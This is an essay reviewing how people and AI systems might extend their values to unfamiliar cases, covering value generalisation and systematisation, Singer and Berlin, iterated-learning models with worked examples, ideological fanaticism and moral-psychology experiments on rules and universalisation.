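People can protect themselves by trying things on a small scale, waiting before doing anything permanent, or learning from someone who has already made the same choice. None of these is certain to work when the situation is new to everyone and the first trial is itself dangerous. Wyeth recognised that an upload would think a great deal between observations and so get little feedback from the world, and he said he would start by running a copy of himself only modestly faster.

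### Several ways to continue one person

Another commenter in the exchange with Pressman partly agreed with both sides. He held that humans are the only valid source of how their values should generalise, but that humans alone don't determine the answer. In his view, someone still has to work out which way of extrapolating a person is that person's natural continuation. He thought this should probably start from one person at a particular time, rather than a mixture of people.

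The online learner shows why this is a problem. A woman of twenty could spend the next thirty years in a convent, in the army or at a trading firm. Each life would give her different losses, so a different rule might come out best in each. She could have low regret and endorse her resulting values in all three, yet end up with different values in each. Wyeth doubts that one person's values always settle in the same place, and guessed in a discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that this depends on the person's environment. That is compatible with his view that people generalise by learning, but it would make an upload's values depend heavily on the life someone arranged for it.

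In some new cases, there is one obvious way to extend a concept. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong gives the example of a car painted a slightly different colour, which is still a car. At the other extreme, someone's understanding of the world changes so deeply that it isn't clear what to do with the old concept. The difficult moral cases are presumably closer to this extreme.

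*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* allows that different ways of extending a value may give different verdicts, and that people may still care about one way because it is theirs, even if nothing makes it objectively correct. They may also have no clear idea of what their way is. The woman of twenty has this problem, because if she told an AI to continue her values the way she would, that instruction might not pick out one answer.

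### Moral philosophy by counterexample

A person can learn that a principle is flawed without harming anyone, by imagining a case in which following it would be terrible. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers whether justice means telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed. He then imagines a friend who lent someone weapons while sane and asks for them back after going mad. Returning them would be wrong, so the principle needs changing.

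In *moral philosophy by counterexample*, someone states a principle, looks for a case where it requires something that another of her values strongly opposes, and then decides whether to amend the principle or give up the other value. Suppose she starts with "return what you borrowed" and adds "unless the owner would use it to hurt someone". She can then test the new version against another case, such as an owner who drives badly and wants his car back.

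An AI researcher, apparently Quintin Pope, argued that a wide range of learning systems would end up doing something like this. He made the argument in a comment on a 2022 essay by Nate Soares, who expects an AI's abilities to generalise further than its values. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When a system learns from rewards in a complicated environment, different parts of it specialise in different situations and learn different values. A person might be patient when teaching and ruthless when playing chess.
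2. Some situations activate several parts at once, and their values conflict.
3. To act coherently, the system needs a joint policy that the parts can all accept.
4. To check a proposed policy, it has to search for situations where the policy would go badly against one of its existing values.

If "moral theory" replaces "joint policy", step 4 describes what Socrates did. Pope concluded that values about how to weigh other values generalise very well, ordinary values moderately well, and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) badly. He admitted that the claim about a wide range of learners would seem like a stretch and that he had argued for it poorly in his comment.

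The method does help with the levers, because imagining a disaster gives a learner some of the information that a real one would, before one happens. But she can recognize an imagined case as terrible only by using values she already has. If she doesn't care about pigs, she can consider any number of cases involving pigs without finding a counterexample. And when she does find a conflict, the method doesn't determine which side she should give up. Two philosophers can agree that a principle leads to a particular result and disagree about whether to reject the principle or accept the result.

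So Pope may be right that many learners would find the same method, but they could still reach very different conclusions because they start with different values. One of his reasons also counts against applying the argument to people. He thought evolution can't have designed human moral theorising because very few humans do any, even now. If so few do, theorising can't be how most people extend their values.

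### Reasoning first and feeling later

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, suggested in a 2025 essay that the brain runs two kinds of learning. One updates beliefs, as when someone hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other updates desires, as when someone tries a new activity and finds she wants to do it again. In his account, a person facing a new moral situation keeps thinking about it from different angles, checks how each makes her feel, and eventually forms a view.

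Byrnes also proposed how people could feel compassion for beings nobody has met. He thinks part of the brain learns to detect other people, but only while real people are present to the senses. When they are absent, it stops learning but keeps operating, so the thought of an alien in pain can trigger it. Most people would feel bad about pressing a button that tortured aliens too far away ever to affect them, and they don't unlearn this just because the aliens never appear. If Byrnes is right, an instinct can extend to new situations before people encounter them because experience doesn't keep correcting it.

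The same arrangement can also preserve mistakes. Byrnes compares it to a fear of spiders that survives thousands of encounters with harmless spiders, because the thought of a spider is enough to set off the fear, and the brain then gets no signal that the fear was unnecessary. Losing such a fear may take carefully designed therapy. Byrnes calls his account of compassion simplified and offers it as a hypothesis.

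A commenter on the essay thought that Byrnes gave instinct too much credit. In his view, people take much of their morality from their culture and use explicit reasoning to extend vague social instincts. After enough exposure to the conclusions, they come to feel them too. His example was utilitarianism and the very wide compassion that some people now draw from it. He said that hardly anyone had such moral intuitions before the eighteenth century, but that some people today feel them viscerally.

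Byrnes replied that the commenter had overstated the break with instinct. He argued that moral movements draw on what already motivates people, such as compassion, justice, spite and righteous anger, and that no movement campaigns over whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves. But incompatible movements can draw on the same instincts, and Byrnes accepted that instincts may not fully determine where people end up.

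Their two accounts fit together fairly well. Instinct limits which conclusions people can come to care about, and reasoning leads them to some of those. Someone might stop eating meat because of an argument and find a year later that the smell of bacon puts her off. Her disgust makes it easier to act on her view, but it isn't further evidence that the view is right, because the argument helped to cause it. Wei Dai and the researcher who replied to him agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other. If people train their feelings to follow their reasoning, they gradually lose that check, and someone who has reasoned her way to a cruel conclusion may come to feel comfortable with it.

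Another participant hoped that most people would end up with similar values after reflecting for a very long time, because they share most of their basic instincts. He gave this a probability of 0.7. He was unsure because the outcome might depend on the path their reflection took, and because their instincts might differ more than people think.

Byrnes added a warning for anyone who consults their own intuitions on this question. When a person asks whether some strange future counts as "human flourishing", she is more or less asking whether it seems good to her, so she uses everything she knows and feels to answer. The concept then seems to extend smoothly to any case. This shows only that she can produce an answer, not that she would still accept it after experience or further thought.

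### Noticing that a case is unfamiliar

Before someone can adjust to a new kind of case, she has to notice that it is new. Stuart Armstrong focused on this skill in several 2026 posts about building AIs that extend human values. *Value generalisation theory of change* starts from the features an agent uses to model its surroundings, such as money, lives or pain. People state their goals in terms of these features, so the goals may stop making sense when the model no longer fits the world. A doctor who wants to prevent suffering knows what that means on a hospital ward, but may not know what it means for a hive mind or a faulty copy of a person. *Value generalisation* is the skill of carrying the old goal into a new model.

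Armstrong thinks extending values is harder than learning facts. Scientists could refine the concept of heat and reject vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special life force, because they could test both against the world. But nobody can drop "suffering" from "prevent suffering" when the concept becomes awkward, and no observation settles what it should then include. This is the same problem as the missing loss in online learning.

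Armstrong describes people as handling a new situation in roughly three steps. They notice that something doesn't fit, pick out the concepts that matter, and weigh those concepts to reach a verdict. He draws on work by the psychologist Gary Klein and others on how experts make sense of confusing situations. He thinks language models are already good at the weighing, but that people are far better at the first two steps, which they do partly by instinct and can't fully explain.

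His main demonstration adapts an old joke. Supposedly, Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong gave the model Claude Fable 5 a story in which a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and says he isn't human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. The model mentioned Diogenes and his chicken, but it defended the fellow's humanity and never raised the possibility that he was a chicken.

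This is weak evidence that people are better at noticing. Armstrong didn't report giving the story to any people, and he concedes that the wording is misleading. Most readers would probably picture a man too. A commenter pointed out that Diogenes's audience could see the bird, while the model had only a few words to go on. Another argued that language models learn from human writing, so their values should extend about as far as people's do and become uncertain in about the same situations.

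Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, the sequel, wants to be able to test whether an AI generalises human values at least as well as any human would. That standard is sensible if people generalise their values well, but his own argument gives some reason to worry that they don't do so reliably. In *Value generalisation theory of change* he says that people don't know what they will prefer in future environments, that they "can and will generalise when the time comes", and that someone will always be able to pressure or trick them into a particular answer. For some future situations, they don't yet have any criteria for what would count as a trick, so an AI faithful to their present values might not treat steering them as wrong.

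The regret bound does not protect against this. It holds even when an adversary chooses every loss, but those losses also determine which rule comes out best, so a learner who follows the method correctly will end up following the rule the adversary chose.

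## The case that people simplify their values into systems

The third camp thinks people often extend their values to new cases by replacing many particular values with a few principles and taking their answers from those. A woman who objects to bullfighting, fur coats and drowning kittens may decide that her real objection is to causing pain for trivial reasons. She then has a view about boiling lobsters alive, although she has never thought about lobsters before. Her principle gives her an answer in advance, which online learning could not guarantee, but the answer may be a bad one.

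### Value systematisation

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) defines the term as a process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler values that apply more widely. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, models this on the history of science, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity and evolutionary theory explained many separate facts about animal behaviour as examples of traits that help animals reproduce.

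A scientist has to balance simplicity against fit with the data. For values, Ngo replaces fit with *conservatism*, meaning how far a new value preserves the values and goals the person already had. Utilitarianism is his clearest example. Utilitarians start with much the same intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. This gives them clear answers where their old values gave none, but they also have to accept many conclusions that most people reject. Ngo therefore thinks that it mainly attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. He also gives some milder examples:

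- Someone who cares about herself and the people around her comes to care about a much wider circle.
- Someone with many separate worries about people harming nature becomes an environmentalist.
- A child who loves winning games grows into an adult who wants large-scale achievements.
- Many Westerners come to judge actions mostly by whether they cause harm, and treat other moral concerns as ways of preventing it.

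People in the last group are much less likely than others to condemn actions that seem disgusting but hurt nobody, such as eating a dead person who had consented to it.

Ngo sums up his idea as "grokking values". Researchers have seen *grokking* in neural networks, mostly small ones that learn arithmetic. A network first memorises the sums in its training set and does badly on others. If researchers keep training it after its score on the training set stops improving, it may eventually get the other sums right too. Ngo gives the standard explanation, that training favours simple solutions and simple solutions generalise well, though he noted in 2023 that nobody fully understood grokking.

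Researchers know that a network has grokked addition because they can check its answers to sums it has never seen. The comparison with human values is limited, because someone who has reduced her values to one principle has no known answers to check it against. Her principle may be right in new situations, or it may be a simpler rule that happens to fit the few cases she learned from.

Ngo thinks values can also become more specific. In what he calls *value concretisation*, someone starts out wanting to do good in general and gradually comes to care mainly about a particular cause. The urge to systematise also varies by subject. People rarely feel a need to systematise their taste in food, and Ngo thinks the urge is strongest in morality. One of his readers added that it may be strongest among educated Westerners, who learned to look for general principles in science and then applied the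 habit to their values.

### Why anyone would give up the old values

One reader asked why systematisation should happen at all. If a woman values honesty, kindness and courage for their own sakes, and then finds a formula that produces all three, she has no obvious reason to start caring about the formula instead. She might use it as a shortcut when she is in a hurry, and check now and then that it still leads to them. On this view, people who start to value the formula itself have simply forgotten that it was a shortcut, so the change would be a form of value drift.

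Ngo replied that the old values often don't give a clear answer to preserve. For example, many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push someone in front of the trolley to stop it. They also think it makes no moral difference whether you do something with a lever or with your hands. Someone who notices the conflict has to find another difference between the cases or give up one of these beliefs, and Ngo thinks capable minds will tend to fix parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

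Wei Dai wasn't sure that this needed fixing, since people go with whichever intuition feels stronger at the time and mostly manage fine. He suggested several other reasons people might simplify their values. They may want to reason explicitly about their values, which means putting them into words, and they can only handle so much complexity in words. Philosophers may gain status from simple theories that fit many intuitions. Ordinary people may want to show that they share their community's values, which is easier if those values are simple enough for others to recognise. Or people may have carried over a taste for simplicity from science, where it works very well, to ethics, where it may not.

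It matters why people simplify their values, because they might endorse some of these reasons and not others. A woman who learned that she had simplified her values to impress her friends would probably want some of the old ones back. A preference for simplicity is easiest to defend if there are moral facts, because a simpler moral theory might then be more likely to be true, as in physics. If her values should instead be judged by her own informed reflection, simplicity matters only as much as she cares about it.

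Ngo accepts that people can lose something important when they simplify their values into a system. His example is someone who values honesty for its own sake, then becomes a utilitarian and concludes that honesty is only useful as a means. She starts lying whenever it helps, which might have appalled her earlier self.

Wei Dai had also noticed that, in people who like such systems, the principles seem to weaken or even remove the intuitions that conflict with them. If so, a system becomes easier to accept the longer someone holds it, because less and less conflicts with it, and that would make it an attractor for that person. But some of Ngo's readers doubted that the old intuitions go away. One thought that people who obey a simplified account of their values against their real ones will usually feel bad about it. Another said that many self-described hardcore utilitarians look more like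 people whose verbal side is fighting with the rest of them.

Another reader doubted that skilled moral judgement gets simpler. Chess players start with a few crude rules, which become more detailed, less conscious and full of exceptions as the players improve. Moral judgement may develop in the same way. Someone objected that chess players have one simple principle behind the exceptions, which is to win. They can also find out whether they won, which gives them a way to tell a useful exception from a bad habit, while a person who makes exceptions to "don't lie" usually has no such test.

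### Singer and Berlin on whether it is an improvement

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that impartial principles improve on instinct. He accepts that evolution explains why people care about their children, other relatives and those who return favours. But people also have to justify their actions to the rest of their group, and "it was good for me" won't persuade anyone else. To give reasons that others could accept, they have to treat their own interests as no more important than other people's. Singer thinks that once they accept this within the group, they have no good reason to stop there. The same reasoning leads them to count the interests of foreigners, and then of animals that can suffer. He compares reasoning to an escalator because someone who steps on may go much further than she intended.

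The argument is weakest where it moves from concern for one's own group to concern for outsiders. "We look after our own" is a reason that everyone inside a group could accept, so having to give reasons doesn't force them to include outsiders. Singer would reply that the boundary is arbitrary, because a foreigner's pain is as bad as a neighbour's. That is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about pain as well as on consistency.

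In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, a 1988 lecture, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued that some values conflict and that no amount of reasoning will make them compatible. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak defenceless, and strict justice may leave no room for mercy. He thought these are all real values that people from very different societies can recognise. In his view, Western thinkers since Plato had mostly assumed that every real question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. If Berlin is right, someone who fits all her values into one system must have left something out.

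Berlin also thought that belief in a final solution was dangerous. If someone is convinced that a plan would make everyone happy forever, any sacrifice can seem justified. He pointed out that the victims' deaths are certain and that the promised harmony never arrives. He preferred trade-offs and compromises that avoid the worst suffering, though he admitted that this was a little dull.

Suppose a mother can pay for her daughter's violin lessons or give the money to a charity that saves strangers' lives. Singer would say that the strangers' interests count for more, though he allows that a society may do best if parents mostly look after their own children. Berlin could agree that she should give the money away, but he would say that she has lost something real and that her regret isn't a sign of muddled thinking. They disagree about whether a conflict between values shows that someone hasn't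 finished reasoning or is just part of having several values.

Berlin's argument about atrocities depends on more than a simple system of values. A plan with one chance in a thousand of saving ten million lives saves 10,000 on average, so even someone who cares only about the number of lives saved couldn't justify killing a million people for it. Berlin's fanatic goes wrong either by being certain that the plan will work or by placing no limit on the value of its goal. The second mistake is worse in one respect, because if the goal is infinitely valuable, any chance of reaching it, however small, seems to justify any amount of harm.

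### Gut feeling against theory

Berlin's worry is close to that of the commenter who rejected, on gut instinct, a golden age built on killing. Wei Dai meant his computer game to show that instinct is no guide in unfamiliar cases. He agreed that reflection often goes wrong too, but saw no remedy except learning to reflect better. Later in the discussion he suggested that intuition and reasoning should check each other.

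This differs from giving gut feelings a veto. A veto can only stop people from doing something, so it would help against the golden age but not against a wrong that already feels normal. A Roman who grew up with slaves in the house had no gut feeling against slavery, and he could only have learned that it was wrong from an argument or from the slaves themselves. The commenter's safeguard works best for people who already feel that wrong acts are wrong.

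Letting intuition veto reasoning would also stop some good ideas. The first smallpox vaccinations put material from a cattle disease into healthy people, and many found this revolting. If intuition and reasoning check each other, people who feel that revulsion have reason both to re-examine the argument for vaccination and to doubt their reaction.

Wei Dai's suggestion doesn't settle what to do when the two still conflict after a second look. The example of the two levers suggests part of an answer. If an action can't be undone, it makes sense to hold off, at least for a while, if either one counts against it. If it can be undone, someone can try it on a small scale and see what happens. But waiting has drawbacks too, as Wei Dai pointed out about never shutting down the game, and some irreversible things happen because people wait.

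### A chain of learners

A claim that people end up with simple systems is more useful if it predicts which systems they end up with, and how often. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) model how languages change when each generation learns from the one before, and the end state of their model can be worked out in advance. The first learner hears some sentences, infers a language from them and then speaks. The second learner hears only what the first one says, and so on down the chain.

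Each learner starts with a *prior*, which is the probability she gives each possible language before hearing anything. She updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(language | data) = P(data | language) × P(language) / P(data).

She then picks a language at random, weighted by these updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under fairly general conditions, a learner's chance of speaking a given language approaches that language's prior probability further down the chain, whatever the first learner spoke. They suggest the same should apply to legends, religious concepts and social norms.

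For a moral version, suppose people follow one of two rules about lying. The simple rule is that lying is always wrong, and people who hold it condemn a lie 90% of the time, since they sometimes slip. Under the nuanced rule, whether a lie is wrong depends on who gets hurt, and people who hold it condemn a lie 40% of the time. Each learner gives the simple rule a prior of 0.8 and the nuanced rule 0.2, then hears the previous person's verdict on one lie.

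If the verdict is strict, the simple rule scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the nuanced rule 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so she adopts the simple rule with probability 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. If the verdict is lenient, the scores are 0.08 and 0.12, and she adopts the simple rule with probability 0.4.

Someone who holds the nuanced rule gives a strict verdict 40% of the time. The next learner therefore adopts the simple rule with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. After someone who holds the simple rule, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. So if p is the chance that one learner holds the simple rule, the chance for the next is

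0.60 + 0.25p.

| Learner | Chance of simple rule, starting from nuanced | Chance of simple rule, starting from simple |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Each step closes three-quarters of the remaining gap to 0.80. The first learner's rule affects the chain only through the verdict she passes on, while the prior affects every learner.

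This prediction is weaker than "values collapse into simple ideologies". About a fifth of learners hold the nuanced rule at any time, however long the chain runs, and a chain that starts with the simple rule becomes more nuanced on average. The model explains how a bias towards simple rules would appear in a culture, but it isn't evidence that people have that bias, because the prior of 0.8 is an assumption. Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to cover anything that makes an idea easier to learn, including limited memory and experience of other subjects, so the bias needn't be innate.

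The model has some experimental support. In Kalish (2007), people learned mathematical functions in a chain like this, and the functions came to reflect the learners' biases, as the model predicts. To test the model on moral rules, researchers would have to measure how easily people learn different rules before running the chain, because if they inferred the biases from the end of the chain, no result could contradict the prediction.

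### What more data changes

If each learner hears ten verdicts instead of one, she can usually tell which rule the person before her holds. The chance that a learner adopts the simple rule from someone who holds the nuanced one falls from 0.60 to about 0.09. In a chain that starts with the nuanced rule, the probability that a learner holds the simple rule still tends to 0.80, but it takes 25 learners to pass 0.75, compared with two to reach it when each hears one verdict. With a hundred verdicts each, the limit is still 0.80, but the chain would keep the nuanced rule for more than twenty million learners on average, which is longer than any human society will last.

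The result changes if learners choose the most probable rule instead of picking at random. A learner who sees one verdict then adopts the simple rule if the verdict is strict and the nuanced rule if it is lenient. Learners switch from the previous holder's simple rule to the nuanced one 10% of the time, and from nuanced to simple 40% of the time, so the long-run probability that a learner holds the simple rule is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.80.

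This matches the prior only by coincidence, since any prior for the simple rule between about 0.31 and 0.86 leads to the same 0.80. Above that range, every learner after the first adopts the simple rule. So learners who slightly prefer the nuanced rule could still end up with the simple one most of the time, because it passes more reliably from one person to the next.

| Verdicts each learner hears | Chance of simple rule one step after nuanced (random choice) | Limit (random choice) | Limit (most probable rule) |
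|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

With two verdicts, almost all learners end up with the simple rule. One strict and one lenient verdict slightly favor the nuanced rule, but not enough to overcome the prior, so a learner who always chooses the more probable rule picks the simple one. With ten verdicts, the evidence usually outweighs the prior. Griffiths and Kalish found the same general pattern in their languages, and concluded that learners who choose this way can turn a weak bias into a strong one.

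In the model, unlike in real communities, all learners share one prior and each learns from one other person. If a learner infers a single rule from what several people say, the prior alone no longer determines the outcome. The kinds of cases that come up can also affect the outcome, so a community that often has to lie to protect refugees might settle on a different rule about lying. The model also leaves out that people can gain followers by being right, or by telling others which side their party takes on a new issue.

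### One mind reflecting alone

The model can also describe one person if each session of reflection counts as a new learner, but this requires some strange assumptions. The person must forget everything between sessions except her last verdict, start each session with the same prior, treat that verdict as evidence about which rule is right, and hear nothing new from anyone else.

The result is very different if she remembers all her verdicts and counts every one as evidence. In each session she picks a rule at random, weighted by its current probability, gives a verdict by that rule and adds the verdict to her evidence. On average, the probability she gives the simple rule stays the same from one session to the next. But in any one life it wanders until it gets very close to 0 or 1, and it stays there.

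If her first verdict came from the nuanced rule, she ends up practically certain of the simple rule 60% of the time and of the nuanced rule 40% of the time. Both rules are now attractors, and which one she settles on depends on where she started. She becomes certain even though she has learned nothing from outside since the first verdict.

She could avoid this by not counting her own verdicts as evidence. Repeating the exercise then wouldn't change her view, and only new arguments, imagined cases or experience could. People seem to sometimes, but not always, count their own verdicts as evidence. Someone who has condemned lying for years, for example, may well treat those judgements as support for the rule that produced them.

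### Fanaticism and the worst atrocities

David Althaus and co-authors, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, examine what can happen when people become certain of a system. They define ideological fanaticism by three traits that reinforce one another:

- absolute certainty about what is true and what is right
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them"
- willingness to use any means, including brutal violence.

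They treat each trait as a matter of degree and think the most dangerous fanatics are high on all three. For example, a "Bayesian Nazi" who wasn't absolutely certain could still change his mind. They don't count strong convictions alone as fanaticism, and mention Martin Luther King, who held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence, built coalitions and opposed violence.

The definition doesn't require simplicity. Someone can be certain of a complicated doctrine, such as the economics in Marx's *Capital*, or hold a simple one with plenty of doubt. Many pacifists follow one simple principle, that killing is always wrong, and it stops them from committing atrocities.

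Althaus and his co-authors judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Holocaust, the killings under Stalin and Mao, and China's Taiping Rebellion, led by a self-proclaimed messiah. Of the other two, they attribute King Leopold's rule in the Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between states. The ten account for 68% of the deaths in the 116 events since 1800 that killed more than 100,000 people. By their classification, fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence and non-fanatical actors for 16%, while democracies of any kind were responsible for less than 3%.

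They acknowledge the weaknesses of this count, saying that they aren't historians and that some death tolls are very uncertain. They split the Second World War into three entries and left out accidental famines and the slave trades, most of whose victims died before 1800. One critic said it was circular to count only intentional killings and then find fanaticism. Althaus replied that the result could have been different, because people also kill deliberately for land, resources or power.

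That is a fair answer, but the count has a more serious limitation as evidence on whether simple systems lead to atrocities. It covers only atrocities and how many of them involved fanatics. To find out how dangerous an ideology is, a researcher would also have to count the movements with similar beliefs that killed nobody.

A sociologist from Indonesia objected that the essay overlooked worldviews that seem moderate and rational to the people who hold them. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of communists. The United States encouraged the killings and provided intelligence, while presenting liberal democracy as a path to freedom for everyone. Counting deaths by type of regime works poorly here because one state did the killing and another helped.

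Althaus agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, and cited the Vietnam War and US support for Pinochet's coup in Chile as further examples. But he argued that fanatical anti-communism had largely driven these crimes, and that they were failures to live up to liberal principles. Other commenters pointed out that communists say the same about Stalin. The comparison will always favor liberalism if every crime of a liberal state counts as a betrayal of its principles but communism is blamed for every crime of a communist state.

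He answered that the two cases differ. Liberal governments, he said, have to get around their own safeguards to commit atrocities, as the CIA did by hiding operations from Congress, and a free press and courts can later expose them. Marxist-Leninist parties removed such safeguards on purpose. This is a better argument because it concerns how institutions work rather than who counts as a true liberal. But liberal governments haven't always needed secrecy. American bombers burned down much of Tokyo in one night in March 1945, killing around 100,000 people, and the government announced the raid to the press.

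His reply also shows that the argument depends heavily on which movements count as fanatical. If American anti-communism counts because it divided the world into good and evil and excused any means, many wars would qualify, and the link between fanaticism and mass killing would become partly true by definition. Having raters classify movements without knowing how many people each movement went on to kill could reduce this problem.

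One reader warned that longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, could also produce fanatics, because an almost infinitely valuable future seems to justify anything done now. Althaus shared this concern. This is Berlin's argument applied to people who might have started with the simple, seemingly harmless principle that future lives count as much as present ones.

The essay also gives a reason not to rely on gut feeling for protection. Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 1,084 people about punishment. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of them thought that, if there is no hell, humanity should build one where the wicked would suffer terribly forever, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These same people also chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved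 this.

Everyone's sense of fair punishment was formed in a world where punishments end by the time the person dies, so endless punishment is far outside that experience. We can't tell from the survey whether these answers came from a desire for revenge or from religious teaching. Either way, these people's instincts don't seem to have stopped them from accepting the idea, at least on a questionnaire.

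Althaus and his co-authors think that fanatics may still endorse their values after careful and informed thought. Those values would then have generalised correctly, if the standard is the person's own reflection.

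## How people judge unfamiliar moral cases in experiments

All three camps make claims about how people respond to unfamiliar moral cases, and psychologists can observe some of this behavior in experiments. They invent a rule, a dilemma or a new kind of fishing hook, describe it to a few hundred people and record their verdicts. In some experiments people extend their values in an orderly way, but in others their verdicts change for reasons they would probably reject if they knew about them.

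### How far a new rule reaches

Suppose a girl learns that it is wrong to drop litter in the playground, and then walks past a crisp packet that someone else dropped. She has broken the rule only if it also forbids leaving other people's litter on the ground, and nobody has told her whether it does.

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied how people judge unfamiliar moral cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, participants saw examples of people breaking a rule and then judged whether other cases broke it too. When the examples showed someone's action causing a bad outcome, participants extended the rule to new actions and outcomes, but not to people who had merely failed to prevent a bad outcome.

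Nichols and colleagues explain this with the *size principle*. When two hypotheses both fit the examples, each new example favours the one that covers fewer cases. Psychologists also use this principle to explain how children learn words. If a child hears the word "fep" three times, each time for a Dalmatian, she will probably decide that it means Dalmatians and not dogs in general, because three Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence if it meant any dog.

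For the playground, suppose there are ten ways to break a broad rule about litter. In four of them a child drops it herself, and in six she leaves litter that she could have picked up. A narrow rule forbids only the first four. If a teacher picks her examples at random from whatever the rule forbids, any particular case of dropping has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the broad one. After n examples, all of dropping, the odds have moved towards the narrow rule by a factor of

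(1/4)ⁿ ÷ (1/10)ⁿ = 2.5ⁿ.

| Examples, all of dropping | Probability of narrow rule, starting from 50% | Probability of narrow rule, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 38% |
| 2 | 86% | 61% |
| 3 | 94% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 96% |

A child who starts out thinking the broad rule four times as likely favours the narrow one after just two examples.

People may need even less evidence than this. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) note that participants in the 2016 experiments settled on a narrow rule after a single example. They suggest that people do this because most rules they have learned are about actions, so they come to expect new rules to be about actions too, rather than because of an innate bias. In the playground case, a child who starts out 80% confident that the rule is narrow reaches 91% after one example.

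Participants were generalising in advance, since they judged kinds of case that the examples hadn't covered. But they were working out what a rule-maker meant, not what is right. The size principle also depends on how the teacher chose her examples. If she mentions only dropping because she never notices who walks past litter, her examples are equally likely under both rules, and the child should stay at 50%.

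That assumption can lead to large errors. Suppose a boy hears ten examples of cruelty, all with human victims, and is choosing between a rule against hurting people and a rule against hurting anything that can suffer. If half of the victims the broad rule protects are people, the ten examples favour the narrow rule by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Even if he began 99% sure of the broad rule, he should end up about 91% sure of the narrow one. If the adults around him never thought about animals, his assumption is false, even though he reasoned correctly from it.

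Copied minds are an even harder case because none exist, so they appear in nobody's examples. In *Rational rules*, Nichols also gives an account of how people come to treat whatever nobody has forbidden as permitted. Someone who has learned both habits would tend to conclude, by orderly reasoning, that an unprecedented act is allowed.

### Judging by universalisation

People can also make up a rule where none exists. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) told participants about 20 holidaymakers fishing in a lake. A new hook would let each person catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad will happen, but if more than seven do, the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

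In one version, the others aren't interested in catching more fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. John's choice has the same consequences in both versions, but 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first and only 44% in the second.

Levine and colleagues explain the difference by *universalisation*, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. This is not quite the familiar question "what if everyone did that?", which would make it wrong to become a dentist, since a society of nothing but dentists would collapse. If everyone merely feels free to become a dentist, most people still won't bother. Their model gives the probability that someone finds an act acceptable as

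1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β)).

Here U(0) is how well things go if nobody does it, and U(n) is how well they go if all n people who want to do it do. The number τ controls how much the difference between U(0) and U(n) matters, and β sets how strict people are when there is no difference. If losing the fish counts as a drop of 1, τ = 1.39 and β = −1.15 reproduce the 76% and the 44%.

Those averages could mean that everyone universalises a little or that a few people do it fully. In another study, each participant judged six versions of the story with different numbers of interested people. 55% always found John's act acceptable and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where the number of interested people became large enough to destroy the fish. So only a minority seems to universalise, at least for this problem.

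A different version of the experiment makes it less likely that participants disliked John for taking advantage of his neighbours' restraint. In this version, the neighbours again wanted the hook, but they refused it out of loyalty to traditional fishing and didn't know that it could harm the fish. When too many hooks would have destroyed the fishery, 51% of participants thought it was acceptable for John to use one, compared with 93% when no number of hooks would have done any harm.

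The samples came from an online panel, and the researchers excluded many people for failing questions about the story, including whether they accepted that nobody else would use the hook. They dropped 39% of participants from the first comparison, 42% from the version about tradition and half from the study with six versions. People who didn't believe that John would be the only one to use the hook may have been reasoning sensibly about real lakes.

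Levine and colleagues also told 191 children aged 4 to 11 a simpler story, in which a boy wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to say this was fine if no other child wanted a stone. The effect was small, and about four in five of those who heard both versions gave the same answer to each.

This is better evidence of generalising in advance than the experiments on rules, because participants had no rule-maker whose intentions they could guess. It also counts against the idea that people reduce their values to a single system, because participants used different principles for different wrongs. When the researchers described various wrongs and offered explanations for them, participants mostly chose universalisation for overfishing and similar cases, but they preferred harm for hitting someone and unfairness for refusing to share.

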